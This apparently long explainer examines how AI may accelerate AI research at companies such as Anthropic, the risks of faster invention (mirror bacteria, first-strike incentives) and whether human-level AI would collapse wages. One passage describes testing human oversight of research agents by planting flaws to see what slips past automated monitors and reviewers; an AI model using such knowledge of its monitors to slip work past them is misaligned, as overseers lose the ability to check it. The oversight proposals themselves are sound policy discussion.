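The 9% estimate is compatible with an r above 1. Ho and Whitfill's estimates are for a future in which AI does all AI research, so every improvement in software enlarges the whole research workforce. People still do much of the work today, which is the period Cunningham and colleagues measure. A company could be below the threshold now and rise above it as it automates more.

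### What could hold research back

*Diminishing returns* are common. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. The exponent β already accounts for this, so diminishing returns would be a separate objection to an estimate of r above 1 only if AI agents ran out of ideas sooner than people do. Cunningham and colleagues mention widespread informal reports that agents working alone on an algorithm soon find little left to improve. Some improvements also have low limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

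Compute for experiments may be a harder limit, because testing a new training method takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not remove the problem by themselves, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training in the same proportion.

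Much therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. They already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones. But some methods bring large gains only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, offers fairly small gains when training compute is low. An AI workforce confined to small experiments might overlook the next such method. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites an interview in which the AI researcher Noam Brown guessed that a company with all the most brilliant people in the world but a hundredth of its current compute would probably make less progress than it does today.

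AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Unless a company buys more chips, running more agents leaves fewer chips for experiments.

*Data* could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have partly avoided this shortage in mathematics and programming by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. Much AI research suits this method, since an agent can change a program, run it and see whether it runs faster. The method is harder to apply to judgements such as which line of research is worth a year's work.

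*Tasks that resist automation* can hold back everything else. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows by how much. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI does 90% of a 100-hour project ten times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to nine, but the other ten remain, so the project takes 19 hours, a gain of about 5.3 times. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the project would still take ten hours, a tenfold gain. Automating 99% of the work at the original tenfold speed would achieve almost as much, a gain of 9.2 times. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* argues that this bottleneck gives companies a growing incentive to hand over the last human tasks, and cites Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person.

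Chan and colleagues point to theoretical work showing that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such obstacles. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of model training it is good at and progress then slows until it can improve the others. For example, if two necessary steps each use half of the compute, making one a hundred times more efficient would cut the total by slightly less than half.

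A big gain in code output can bring a much smaller gain in research. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged roughly eight times as much code per day as in 2024. On the forum LessWrong, Kwa, a METR researcher, considers what this implies for research. If coding always had to keep pace with the rest of the work, faster programming could increase code output only up to a limit. A commenter points out that if the rest takes half the time, code output could at most double. An eightfold rise suggests that engineers now write a lot of code that used not to be worth the effort, and such code is probably less valuable on average. Another point raised in the discussion is that a team can test more product ideas when code is easier to produce, but good ones turn up about as often as before. Kwa warns that some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions and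 conclusion.

Extra researchers can't easily shorten long training runs, the largest of which last three months or more. But companies can overlap runs and keep improving a model after its main training. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. More efficient training would shorten the wait further, but Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much these methods can help.

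### How much faster is Anthropic moving?

In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) said that the company had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. METR's later study suggests that this is happening. The Indian Express reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

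METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

This is still not self-sustaining acceleration. Training compute kept growing during the period, even if no faster than before, and nobody knows whether progress would still have sped up if that growth had stopped.

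In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported far larger gains, saying the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because respondents put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person does not mean an equal gain for the company. The claim could still be consistent with a modest overall gain. Under Amdahl's law, if AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the company would be only 1.8 times as fast.

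The benchmark trend may overstate how much the models have improved, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make progress in 2026 look faster by comparison.

Anthropic's own estimates were lower than METR's. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. The September estimate was a lower bound, so it does not contradict METR's.

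thezvi notes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. A single jump and a lasting acceleration look much the same for the first few months. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely, but they cover a short period and outsiders can't inspect them.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that Anthropic told investors in November it might soon meet its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Based on her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had probably met it already.

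METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it said it was not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, so readers cannot judge it.

The main sources of evidence also come partly from the same people. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill worked on both the METR study and the economic model that gives the 15% threshold, and Whitfill also produced the estimates of r with Ho. A single mistaken assumption about how AI research works could therefore affect all three.

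### Why physical technology may lag

Even if AI research sped up greatly, most other technology might keep advancing at about its old pace. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the *narrow* abilities that improve algorithms from the *broad* ones that raise economic output. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research requires only the narrow ones. AI could become extremely good at making training cheaper while improving much more slowly at running a factory or planning a clinical trial. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with fast progress in software, mathematics and games.

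Improved software can feed back into research almost immediately, but improved hardware usually takes years because companies have to build factories and install machines. Chan and colleagues add that even AI far better than people at most things might not speed up technology much, because scientists need time for experiments, manufacturers have to obtain specialised materials, and regulators may have to approve the results.

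Suppose that a new battery takes two years to design and eight to build, test and prepare for production. An AI that finished the design instantly would cut the total from ten years to eight, making the project only 1.25 times faster. The AI would save more time if its designs needed fewer prototypes, or if a good simulation could replace some of the tests.

Local politics can also slow the building of AI's own infrastructure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

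These delays could shrink. AI already helps design chips, and Chan and colleagues suggest that it could speed up robotics enough to automate chip production. Higher revenue from AI can also pay for more compute, which improves the models and brings in more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues expect such economic loops to be slower than the software loop. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could still bring forward medical cures and new manufacturing methods by years or decades, and the new capabilities could be dangerous as well as useful.

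### Making research automation visible

AI companies hold most of the data that would settle these questions. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on the share of research budgets spent on running AI agents, which they need to estimate the strength of the feedback loop. They ask companies to publish this share, along with spending on staff and experiments, the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and the proportion of technical advances that AI produces.

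They also suggest experiments in which a company randomly gives some teams extra researchers and others extra compute, then compares their progress. That would be expensive. Asking research managers how much more they could achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both would be much cheaper.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports from the companies whose systems are best at AI research. The reports would go to officials and independent auditors and cover the pace of progress, the extent of automation, the main bottlenecks and any incidents involving internal AI systems. Existing rules either don't adequately cover AI that a company uses only internally or don't specify what the company must report. Auditors could also work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

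*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* focuses on how much people still control. It proposes that companies report the level of automation for each kind of research task, not just an average. They would also report how much compute agents may spend without permission and which decisions only people may make. To test whether human oversight works, a company would plant deliberate flaws in the agents' work and count how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American airports test their baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens.

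California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that the state require companies to report levels of automation. Publishing all the details could help other developers speed up, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's report. Confidential reports to government, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also proposes, would reduce that risk, but officials would need experts to interpret them. METR described its access to Anthropic's data as unprecedented, but its researchers still disagreed about some of the findings, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

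## Why would faster research create new kinds of catastrophe?

Faster research would bring dangerous inventions sooner as well as useful ones, and leave less time to prepare for each. The problem is worst when an invention can do harm almost immediately but protection must first reach millions of people. The danger depends largely on whether AI speeds up research in biology, manufacturing and weapons, which is less certain than a speedup in software.

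### Drawing from the urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far through luck.

An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could have banned nuclear physics and confiscated glass, but scientists elsewhere would have made the same discovery and pieces of glass would have remained everywhere.

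He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out such an attack whatever the punishment. At a rate of one in a million, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 attackers. If only 10,000 specialists could build the weapon, and they were no more violent than anyone else, the expected number of attackers among them would be 0.01. The danger therefore depends on how many people can use a technology as well as on how much it destroys. *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues, 2025) points out that automated engineering could increase both, because more people could solve more technical problems, including harmful ones.

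Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, and no mechanism reliably solves global problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world economic output of more than half for over a decade.

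Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, faster research might only bring the disaster forward, since slower research would eventually reach the same invention. Faster research makes a catastrophe more likely only if the world would have been better prepared at the later date.

### Viruses spread, vaccines have to be delivered

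Chan and colleagues give one reason faster research could create new kinds of catastrophe. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own. Someone has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

The online essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues, in reply to Bostrom, that faster research also finds antidotes sooner. But an antidote doesn't protect anyone until people have it. Suppose a virus does its harm at once, and a vaccine takes three years to make and deliver after scientists have designed it. If AI makes design ten times faster but leaves delivery unchanged, the vaccine still arrives three years after it is designed, too late to prevent the harm.

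| Order of discovery at today's pace | Result at today's pace | Result with design ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine five years before virus | Everyone protected two years early | Unprotected for 2.5 years |
| Vaccine five years after virus | Unprotected for 8 years | Unprotected for 3.5 years |

In this made-up example, speeding up design does harm if protection would otherwise have arrived before the threat, and helps if it would have arrived afterwards. As design gets faster, the unprotected period approaches three years, because delivering the vaccine still takes that long.

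Developers usually need to identify a virus before they can design a vaccine against it, so vaccines tend to fit the second row. Air filters and disease monitoring can work against pathogens that nobody has seen yet, so they can be in place before a new one appears. A sudden acceleration in research could produce new pathogens before these defenses are ready.

AI might also speed up the delivery of defences. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a well-known scenario of runaway AI progress. He reasons that if the strongest AI could cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. This is a good objection to any scenario in which only attackers get vastly better manufacturing. It is less reassuring if AI speeds up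 design years before it speeds up construction.

Software is the most likely exception to the timing problem. A company can send a repair to millions of computers within hours at almost no cost, so Chan and colleagues think that digital attacks and defences could keep pace with each other. They add that human organisations could still slow the defenders down. For instance, a hospital may be unable to restart the computer that controls a scanner until the weekend, and an attacker could strike before then.

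### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed nucleotides in its DNA. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms.

*Scientists warn of 'unprecedented' risks of research into mirror life* (Hunt, 2024) reports that 38 scientists working in nine countries warned in the journal *Science* in December 2024 against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. Immune systems identify invaders by the shapes of their molecules, and might not recognise reversed ones. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They asked governments and institutions not to permit research aimed at creating these bacteria,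 and funders not to pay for it, unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

Some of the scientists had once hoped to create mirror organisms, which makes their warning more credible, but much of it is extrapolation. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by the hosts of a September 2026 meeting on the subject in Singapore, concedes that nobody can confirm some of the risks without making such an organism. A mirror bacterium would also start at a disadvantage, because it could use fewer of the nutrients in nature.

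Defence against mirror bacteria looks unusually hard. Chemists could make mirror-image antibiotics much more easily than anyone could make the bacteria, but the drugs would work far less well in patients whose immune systems did not respond. It would also be impossible to treat every infected forest. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, so they see little use in waiting for early signs of trouble before tightening the rules.

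Since the warning, institutions have moved from funding the goal to opposing it:

- In 2019 the US National Science Foundation had awarded nearly $4 million for work towards synthetic mirror cells, according to a brief by the Congressional Research Service (2025).
- In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, as BBC Science Focus reports. Their brief, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, calls for international guardrails well before anyone can create it.
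- UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium.
- In July 2026 the United States prohibited federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, under ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026). (ASPR is the federal health-preparedness agency.)

The American policy does not ban privately funded work, according to the research-training provider CITI Program, and there is no binding global ban. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now actively trying to make mirror bacteria. But Kalra and colleagues note that some laboratories have stated a viable mirror cell as a goal.

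A complete ban on the field would also stop work on mirror-image molecules that cannot reproduce, which are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly. One drug for dialysis patients consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. Scientists haven't agreed at what stage of work toward a mirror organism a ban should begin, since some of the same methods are used to make these molecules.

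In 2024 the scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and that creating them within ten years would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project. The American funding ban came 19 months after the warning, which is soon enough if the work does take a decade. If AI had cut the remaining work from ten years to one, the ban would have come too late. A speedup that large seems unlikely while the work depends on slow laboratory experiments, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2026 that sufficiently powerful AI could shorten the time considerably.

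### Atomically precise manufacturing

Atomically precise manufacturing would build objects by putting atoms or molecules exactly where a design requires them. The Future of Humanity Institute's 2014 brief describes small home machines that could make a wide variety of products very cheaply. Arms control would become far harder because governments could no longer rely on watching factories. According to the brief, the first country to have the technology could also quickly grow richer and produce new weapons in bulk, which might start an arms race.

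Scientists dispute whether such machines are possible. In a published exchange in 2003, the chemist Richard Smalley objected that mechanical "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place individual atoms, because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms. The engineer Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea, replied that his designs did not need fingers, and that living cells already assemble complicated molecules. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become.

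There is therefore less reason to worry about this technology than about mirror bacteria. Ordinary bacteria show that a cell can work, and the mirror version would follow nearly the same chemistry. Nothing comparable shows that a home machine could assemble a wide range of solid products atom by atom. Chan and colleagues name atom-by-atom manufacturing among the technologies that an intelligence explosion could bring forward, but that could happen only if it is physically possible.

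### When a rival may strike first

Some inventions are dangerous because they change what a sensible government would do. Bostrom gives an example from the Cold War. Until the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned more towards attacking Soviet nuclear forces first in a crisis. Missile submarines then made such an attack much less attractive, because neither side expected to find and destroy all of the other's submarines before they could retaliate. A technology that made submarines easy to track would make striking first more attractive again.

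Rapid AI progress could create a similar temptation before anyone has built the new weapon. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that rivals might attack or threaten to attack before that happens. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance of eventual defeat if it waits and a 30% chance of disaster if it attacks. It should wait. If it comes to believe that its rival's research will raise the chance of defeat to 60%, attacking looks safer, so even a mistaken belief could start a war.

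A lead in AI might not be decisive, because a rival with well-hidden nuclear weapons could still retaliate. Chan and colleagues also note that advances in areas that favour defence could make the world more stable. Relations between the countries matter too. Bostrom remarks that the Cold War version would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Chan and colleagues suggest precautions such as sharing incident reports, negotiating limits on destabilising uses of AI, and making clear in advance whether and how a country would deter a rival from scaling up automated research.

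Secrecy can make the fear worse. Kalra and colleagues advise the United States to commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so, and to work with China as well as its allies. They worry that an alliance against rivals would provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

### A century in a decade

These problems could all arrive close together. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, and that human institutions such as legislatures, courts and diplomatic services would still work at roughly their old pace.

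A Future of Humanity Institute brief co-written by MacAskill calls the development of nuclear weapons extremely rapid, because the bombing of Hiroshima came only six years after Einstein's warning letter to President Roosevelt. If research had moved ten times faster, the gap would have been about seven months, and governments would have faced the century's other inventions within ten years.

The main reply is that testing, supply chains and regulation would still slow the use of new technology. Chan and colleagues also point out that AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it surpasses humans at everything, which would give society more time.

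Some of these delays slow defenders more than attackers. A drug company must prove that its vaccine is safe, while a terrorist can ignore safety rules. A government at war may waive the rules for its weapons and keep them for everything else. The need for materials and working prototypes is a better safeguard because it slows attackers as well. The reply is therefore stronger against predictions that the whole economy would change within a few years than against the risk of a single dangerous invention that needs little equipment and no customers.

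Institutions can gain time by preparing before an emergency. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments write response plans and learn to use AI safely in their own work, because legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up.

### Speeding up protection first

Differential technological development is the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom, who proposed it in 2002, argues that it can help even if people will eventually invent everything they can. A vaccine does more good if it is ready before the disease spreads than if it arrives a year later. He would discourage research that makes it cheaper to enrich uranium, for example, and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

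Governments could apply the policy to AI by giving protective projects more computing power, offering prizes, or promising to buy a product if someone develops it. Chan and colleagues suggest all three for steering AI research where ordinary incentives fall short, and separately recommend funding medical defences against AI-enabled biological threats. In the vaccine example above, spending on factories and delivery would shorten the three years that faster design left unchanged.

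The policy requires people to tell in advance which research is dangerous. The mirror-life scientists managed this, but the danger they identified was unusually clear. One discovery often leads to both protective and dangerous technology, and researchers competing for money and prestige have little reason to hold back. Protection may also be much harder to invent than the weapon. For mirror life, Kalra and colleagues put prevention first and treat countermeasures as a limited fallback.

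If attackers would keep their advantage however far technology advanced, inventing technologies in a better order could only buy time. Bostrom considers far stronger policing and global governance for such cases. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that AI monitors for signs of an attack, and calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. One commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* stresses that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only on the assumption that a single malicious act could start a pandemic that kills billions. Bostrom acknowledges serious potential downsides but says almost nothing about them in the paper. The most obvious is that a government able to watch everyone could use the system to make its rule permanent.

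## Would human-level AI leave most people without paid work?

Human-level AI could push most people's wages below what they need to live on, even if they can still find jobs. Automation can raise wages as long as some valuable tasks need a person, and it generally has since the Industrial Revolution. But if AI can do every task, employers have little reason to pay a person more than the AI would cost.

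### Why past automation did not end work

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain the effects of automation by treating a job as a set of tasks. A nurse, for example, takes blood samples, records the results and reassures patients. When a machine takes over one of these tasks, the workers who did it lose that source of pay, which economists call displacement. But the service also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, and demand grows for the tasks that people still do. New technology also creates new tasks, such as repairing the machines.

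Displacement can outweigh the gains if the machine saves little money. Say a company pays workers $1,000 to do a task. If a machine does it for $950, the workers lose $1,000 in wages and the company saves only $50. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation". If the machine does it for $100, the workers lose the same wages, but the company saves $900, and much of that will be spent on things that people help to produce. So if people have other work to go to, a machine that saves little can hurt them more than one that saves a lot.

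*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for Anthropic's research institute, quantifies these effects. In its middle scenario for early 2030, AI affects 30% of the economy's tasks, companies use it for 40% of that work, and each use cuts the cost by about 36%. Wages end up 1.9% higher than without AI. They would be about 5.5% higher if investors could build data centres and other equipment fast enough to keep up with demand, but building takes time, so the owners of existing equipment collect part of the gain.

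The amount of work in an economy can grow, so automating a job doesn't necessarily leave one job fewer. The mistaken belief that the amount is fixed is called the "lump of labour" fallacy. Imagine that AI lets lawyers review 10% more contracts an hour. If the number of contracts were fixed, law firms would need about 9% fewer hours of work. But cheaper reviews attract more clients. Under Korinek and colleagues' assumptions, about half of the labour saved would go into reviewing extra contracts, and only the other half would have to move to other work.

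Arguments of this kind persuaded many economists that AI would not cause mass unemployment. Naudé (2019), in *The Race against the Robots and the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake*, concluded that massive job losses were not imminent. He noted that automation usually replaces tasks rather than whole jobs, that it had created more jobs than it destroyed, and that AI was expensive and slow to spread. He also thought that AI innovation was slowing down, which turned out to be wrong. The historical record of job creation is stronger evidence, but it comes from machines that could each do only a few things.

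### When AI can do the new tasks too

The lump of labour fallacy is the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. Even if the amount grows, people may not be the ones who do the new work. They may always want more healthcare, better food and new kinds of entertainment, but if AI can supply all of these at a lower cost, employers will give the extra work to AI. A weaver who lost his job to a power loom could learn to do something that no loom could do. A worker replaced by AI won't have that option if the same AI can also learn the new job.

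Korinek and colleagues represent this with a number they call the reinstatement ratio. If AI automates 100 tasks and 60 new human tasks appear, the ratio is 0.6 and people lose 40 tasks overall. Human-level AI could push the ratio towards zero, even if new products and services kept appearing.

Korinek and Suh (2024) give a reason to expect that human-level AI would leave most people without paid work. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, they argue that new jobs only recombine basic mental tasks that people already did. Writing prompts for an AI system, which seemed like a new occupation, consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. An AI that could do each of these tasks could do the new job as soon as the job existed. However, combining the tasks might be a separate skill. AI agents already complete many short tasks but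 still fail at long projects made up of them, so people may do new jobs for a while before AI can take them over.

### A ceiling on wages

Even if AI were better than people at everything, using it for everything might not make economic sense. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is more efficient at producing every good. Under this principle, called comparative advantage, each country does best by concentrating on the goods for which it gives up the least of everything else. A chip used to care for patients can't design drugs at the same time, so if designing drugs is worth more, it makes sense to leave some of the care to people.

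The principle explains why people could still have work, but it doesn't guarantee them good pay. Suppose a person provides 5 units of care an hour, and AI provides 50 units using $2 worth of compute. Each unit of AI care costs 4 cents, so nobody will pay the person more than 20 cents an hour.

Now suppose drug companies and other users bid the price of the same compute up to $200. AI care then costs $4 a unit, and the ceiling on the person's wage rises to $20 an hour. The ceiling is a hundred times higher because compute is scarce, with no change in how well the person or the AI does the job. It would fall again if companies built enough new data centres to bring the price of compute down.

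What the wage can buy matters more than its dollar value. In both cases an hour's pay at the ceiling buys five units of care. If AI had also cut the price of food and housing to a hundredth, 20 cents would buy as much of them as $20 had before. But rent and electricity might not fall that far, because AI can't create more land in the middle of a city and data centres compete with households for electricity. A carer earning 20 cents an hour couldn't pay today's rent, however cheap care had become.

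### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh built a model to find out when wages would collapse in this way. They define AGI as AI that can do every task people can do, which is a stricter standard than being able to do most professions. In their model, tasks differ in how much compute a machine needs to do them, and machines take over harder tasks as computing improves. The tasks complement one another, so making one cheaper raises the value of the rest.

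Automation pushes wages down by crowding workers into the tasks that remain, while investment pushes wages up by adding machines that make the remaining human work more valuable. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and points out that wages can fall even if machines never take over every task.

A simple formula shows when people stop being scarce. Let K be the amount of work that machines could do and L the amount that people could do. Labour loses its scarcity when the share of tasks open to machines reaches:

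K / (K + L)

If machines can do ten times as much work as people, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91% of tasks. In one of the paper's examples, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines reach the threshold. Only people can do the last 9% of tasks, but there are too many people for so few tasks, so some do the same work as machines for the same pay.

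Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. The 20-year and 5-year deadlines come from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for when AGI might arrive.

| Scenario | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Some tasks always remain too complex for machines. The share that only people can do shrinks by about 1% a year. | Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise with it. |
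| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years. | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation. |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years. | Wages collapse after about 3 years. |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of others resists. | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9, when investment has caught up. |

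With the paper's starting values, wages that collapse end up about 64% below their initial level. In the baseline AGI scenario, they stay there while the economy grows 18% a year, so workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. The growth rate follows from assumptions about how productive machines would be, and nobody has measured how complex all human tasks are, so the scenarios are more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting a date.

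Two extensions of the model change its wage predictions. In the first, production also requires something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and wages eventually collapse even under business as usual. They peak after about ten years in the paper's example, because the shortage limits investment. In the second, AI also automates research, and the faster technological progress can raise wages again after they have collapsed. This recovery depends on progress in the technology people use to produce goods, which might speed up much less than AI software.

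### "We Won't Be Missed"

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what would happen in the long run if AI could do all valuable work and compute kept growing without limit. He divides work into *bottleneck* and *supplementary* work. The economy needs more bottleneck work, such as producing energy and advancing science, to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts, can stay at the same level while everything else expands.

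In his model, AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Comparative advantage does not reserve any of this work for humans, because the number of workers is limited while compute keeps growing. For example, if only people produced energy and AI did everything else, a shortage of energy would soon hold back the whole economy, and it would become profitable to use AI for energy too. Once AI does the work, the cost of compute sets its price, as in the care example.

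A person's wage therefore approaches the value of the compute that would replace them. Some supplementary work may still be done entirely by people, because so many are available to do it that their wages are too low to justify spending compute on replacing them. Restrepo wrote that much of today's work "may never be automated", but he expected the people who did it to have no prospect of steadily rising pay. Fortune (2026) reported his argument more strongly, as meaning that most human work won't be automated.

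Workers' share of total income falls towards zero because compute grows and the human workforce doesn't. If all human work were worth 1 unit of compute and the economy also had 99 units of actual compute, workers could receive at most 1% of income. Restrepo cites rough estimates of 10^21 operations a second for the world's computers and between 10^16 and 10^18 for a human brain. By those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the world's computers, and computing capacity would have to double about 16 to 23 times to match them. Workers' share could drop much sooner if AI needs far less computation than a brain to do the same job, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic.

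Restrepo nevertheless concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. He assumes that the economy uses its workers efficiently, which implies that they could not earn more in the zone than outside it. Because the result concerns total wages, some individuals could still lose a great deal.

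This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, because the two papers use different baselines. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers also earn the same after full automation as they would if machines did nothing. People today earn much more than that, because machines already do a lot of the work and human labour is scarce in the rest. Full automation would end that scarcity, so wages would fall.

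Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make a similar objection in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo. They find it unclear whether moving from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers, and call the gain "much less assured" than Restrepo suggests. They also cite historical evidence that wages fall when automation mostly takes over the tasks that need the most expertise.

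The zone without AI would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo accepts that his argument about wages fails in that case. He replies that AI would help to expand these supplies, and that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That increase would do little for tenants, who would pay higher rent and own none of the land.

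### What could keep people in work

Both models assume that AI becomes able to do all, or nearly all, tasks. The case for lasting human work depends mostly on tasks that AI remains unable to do or that people choose not to use it for.

When AI makes most of a project cheap, the part it can't do becomes more valuable. If software for a new hospital costs almost nothing, the hospital can spend more on the electricians who wire it. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's office and professional work by 2030. Wages in those occupations are then 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34% higher. This benefit to workers shrinks as AI takes over more tasks, because more people compete for each task that remains.

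Many of the remaining tasks would probably be physical. Korinek and Suh mention Moravec's paradox, the observation that some things people do without thinking, such as seeing or walking over rough ground, are hard for machines. An office worker who lost her job to software could retrain as a plumber, but that takes time, and new plumbers would compete with existing ones for customers. The 2030 scenarios leave out rapid progress in robotics, so the 34% gain could shrink or disappear if robots improved quickly.

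Customers may also prefer to have a person do the work. Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute could replace athletes, because people watch sport for human struggle and achievement. They add that people spend more of their income on things like healthcare, education and entertainment as they grow richer. Some of this spending could support human workers if customers still wanted people to do these jobs.

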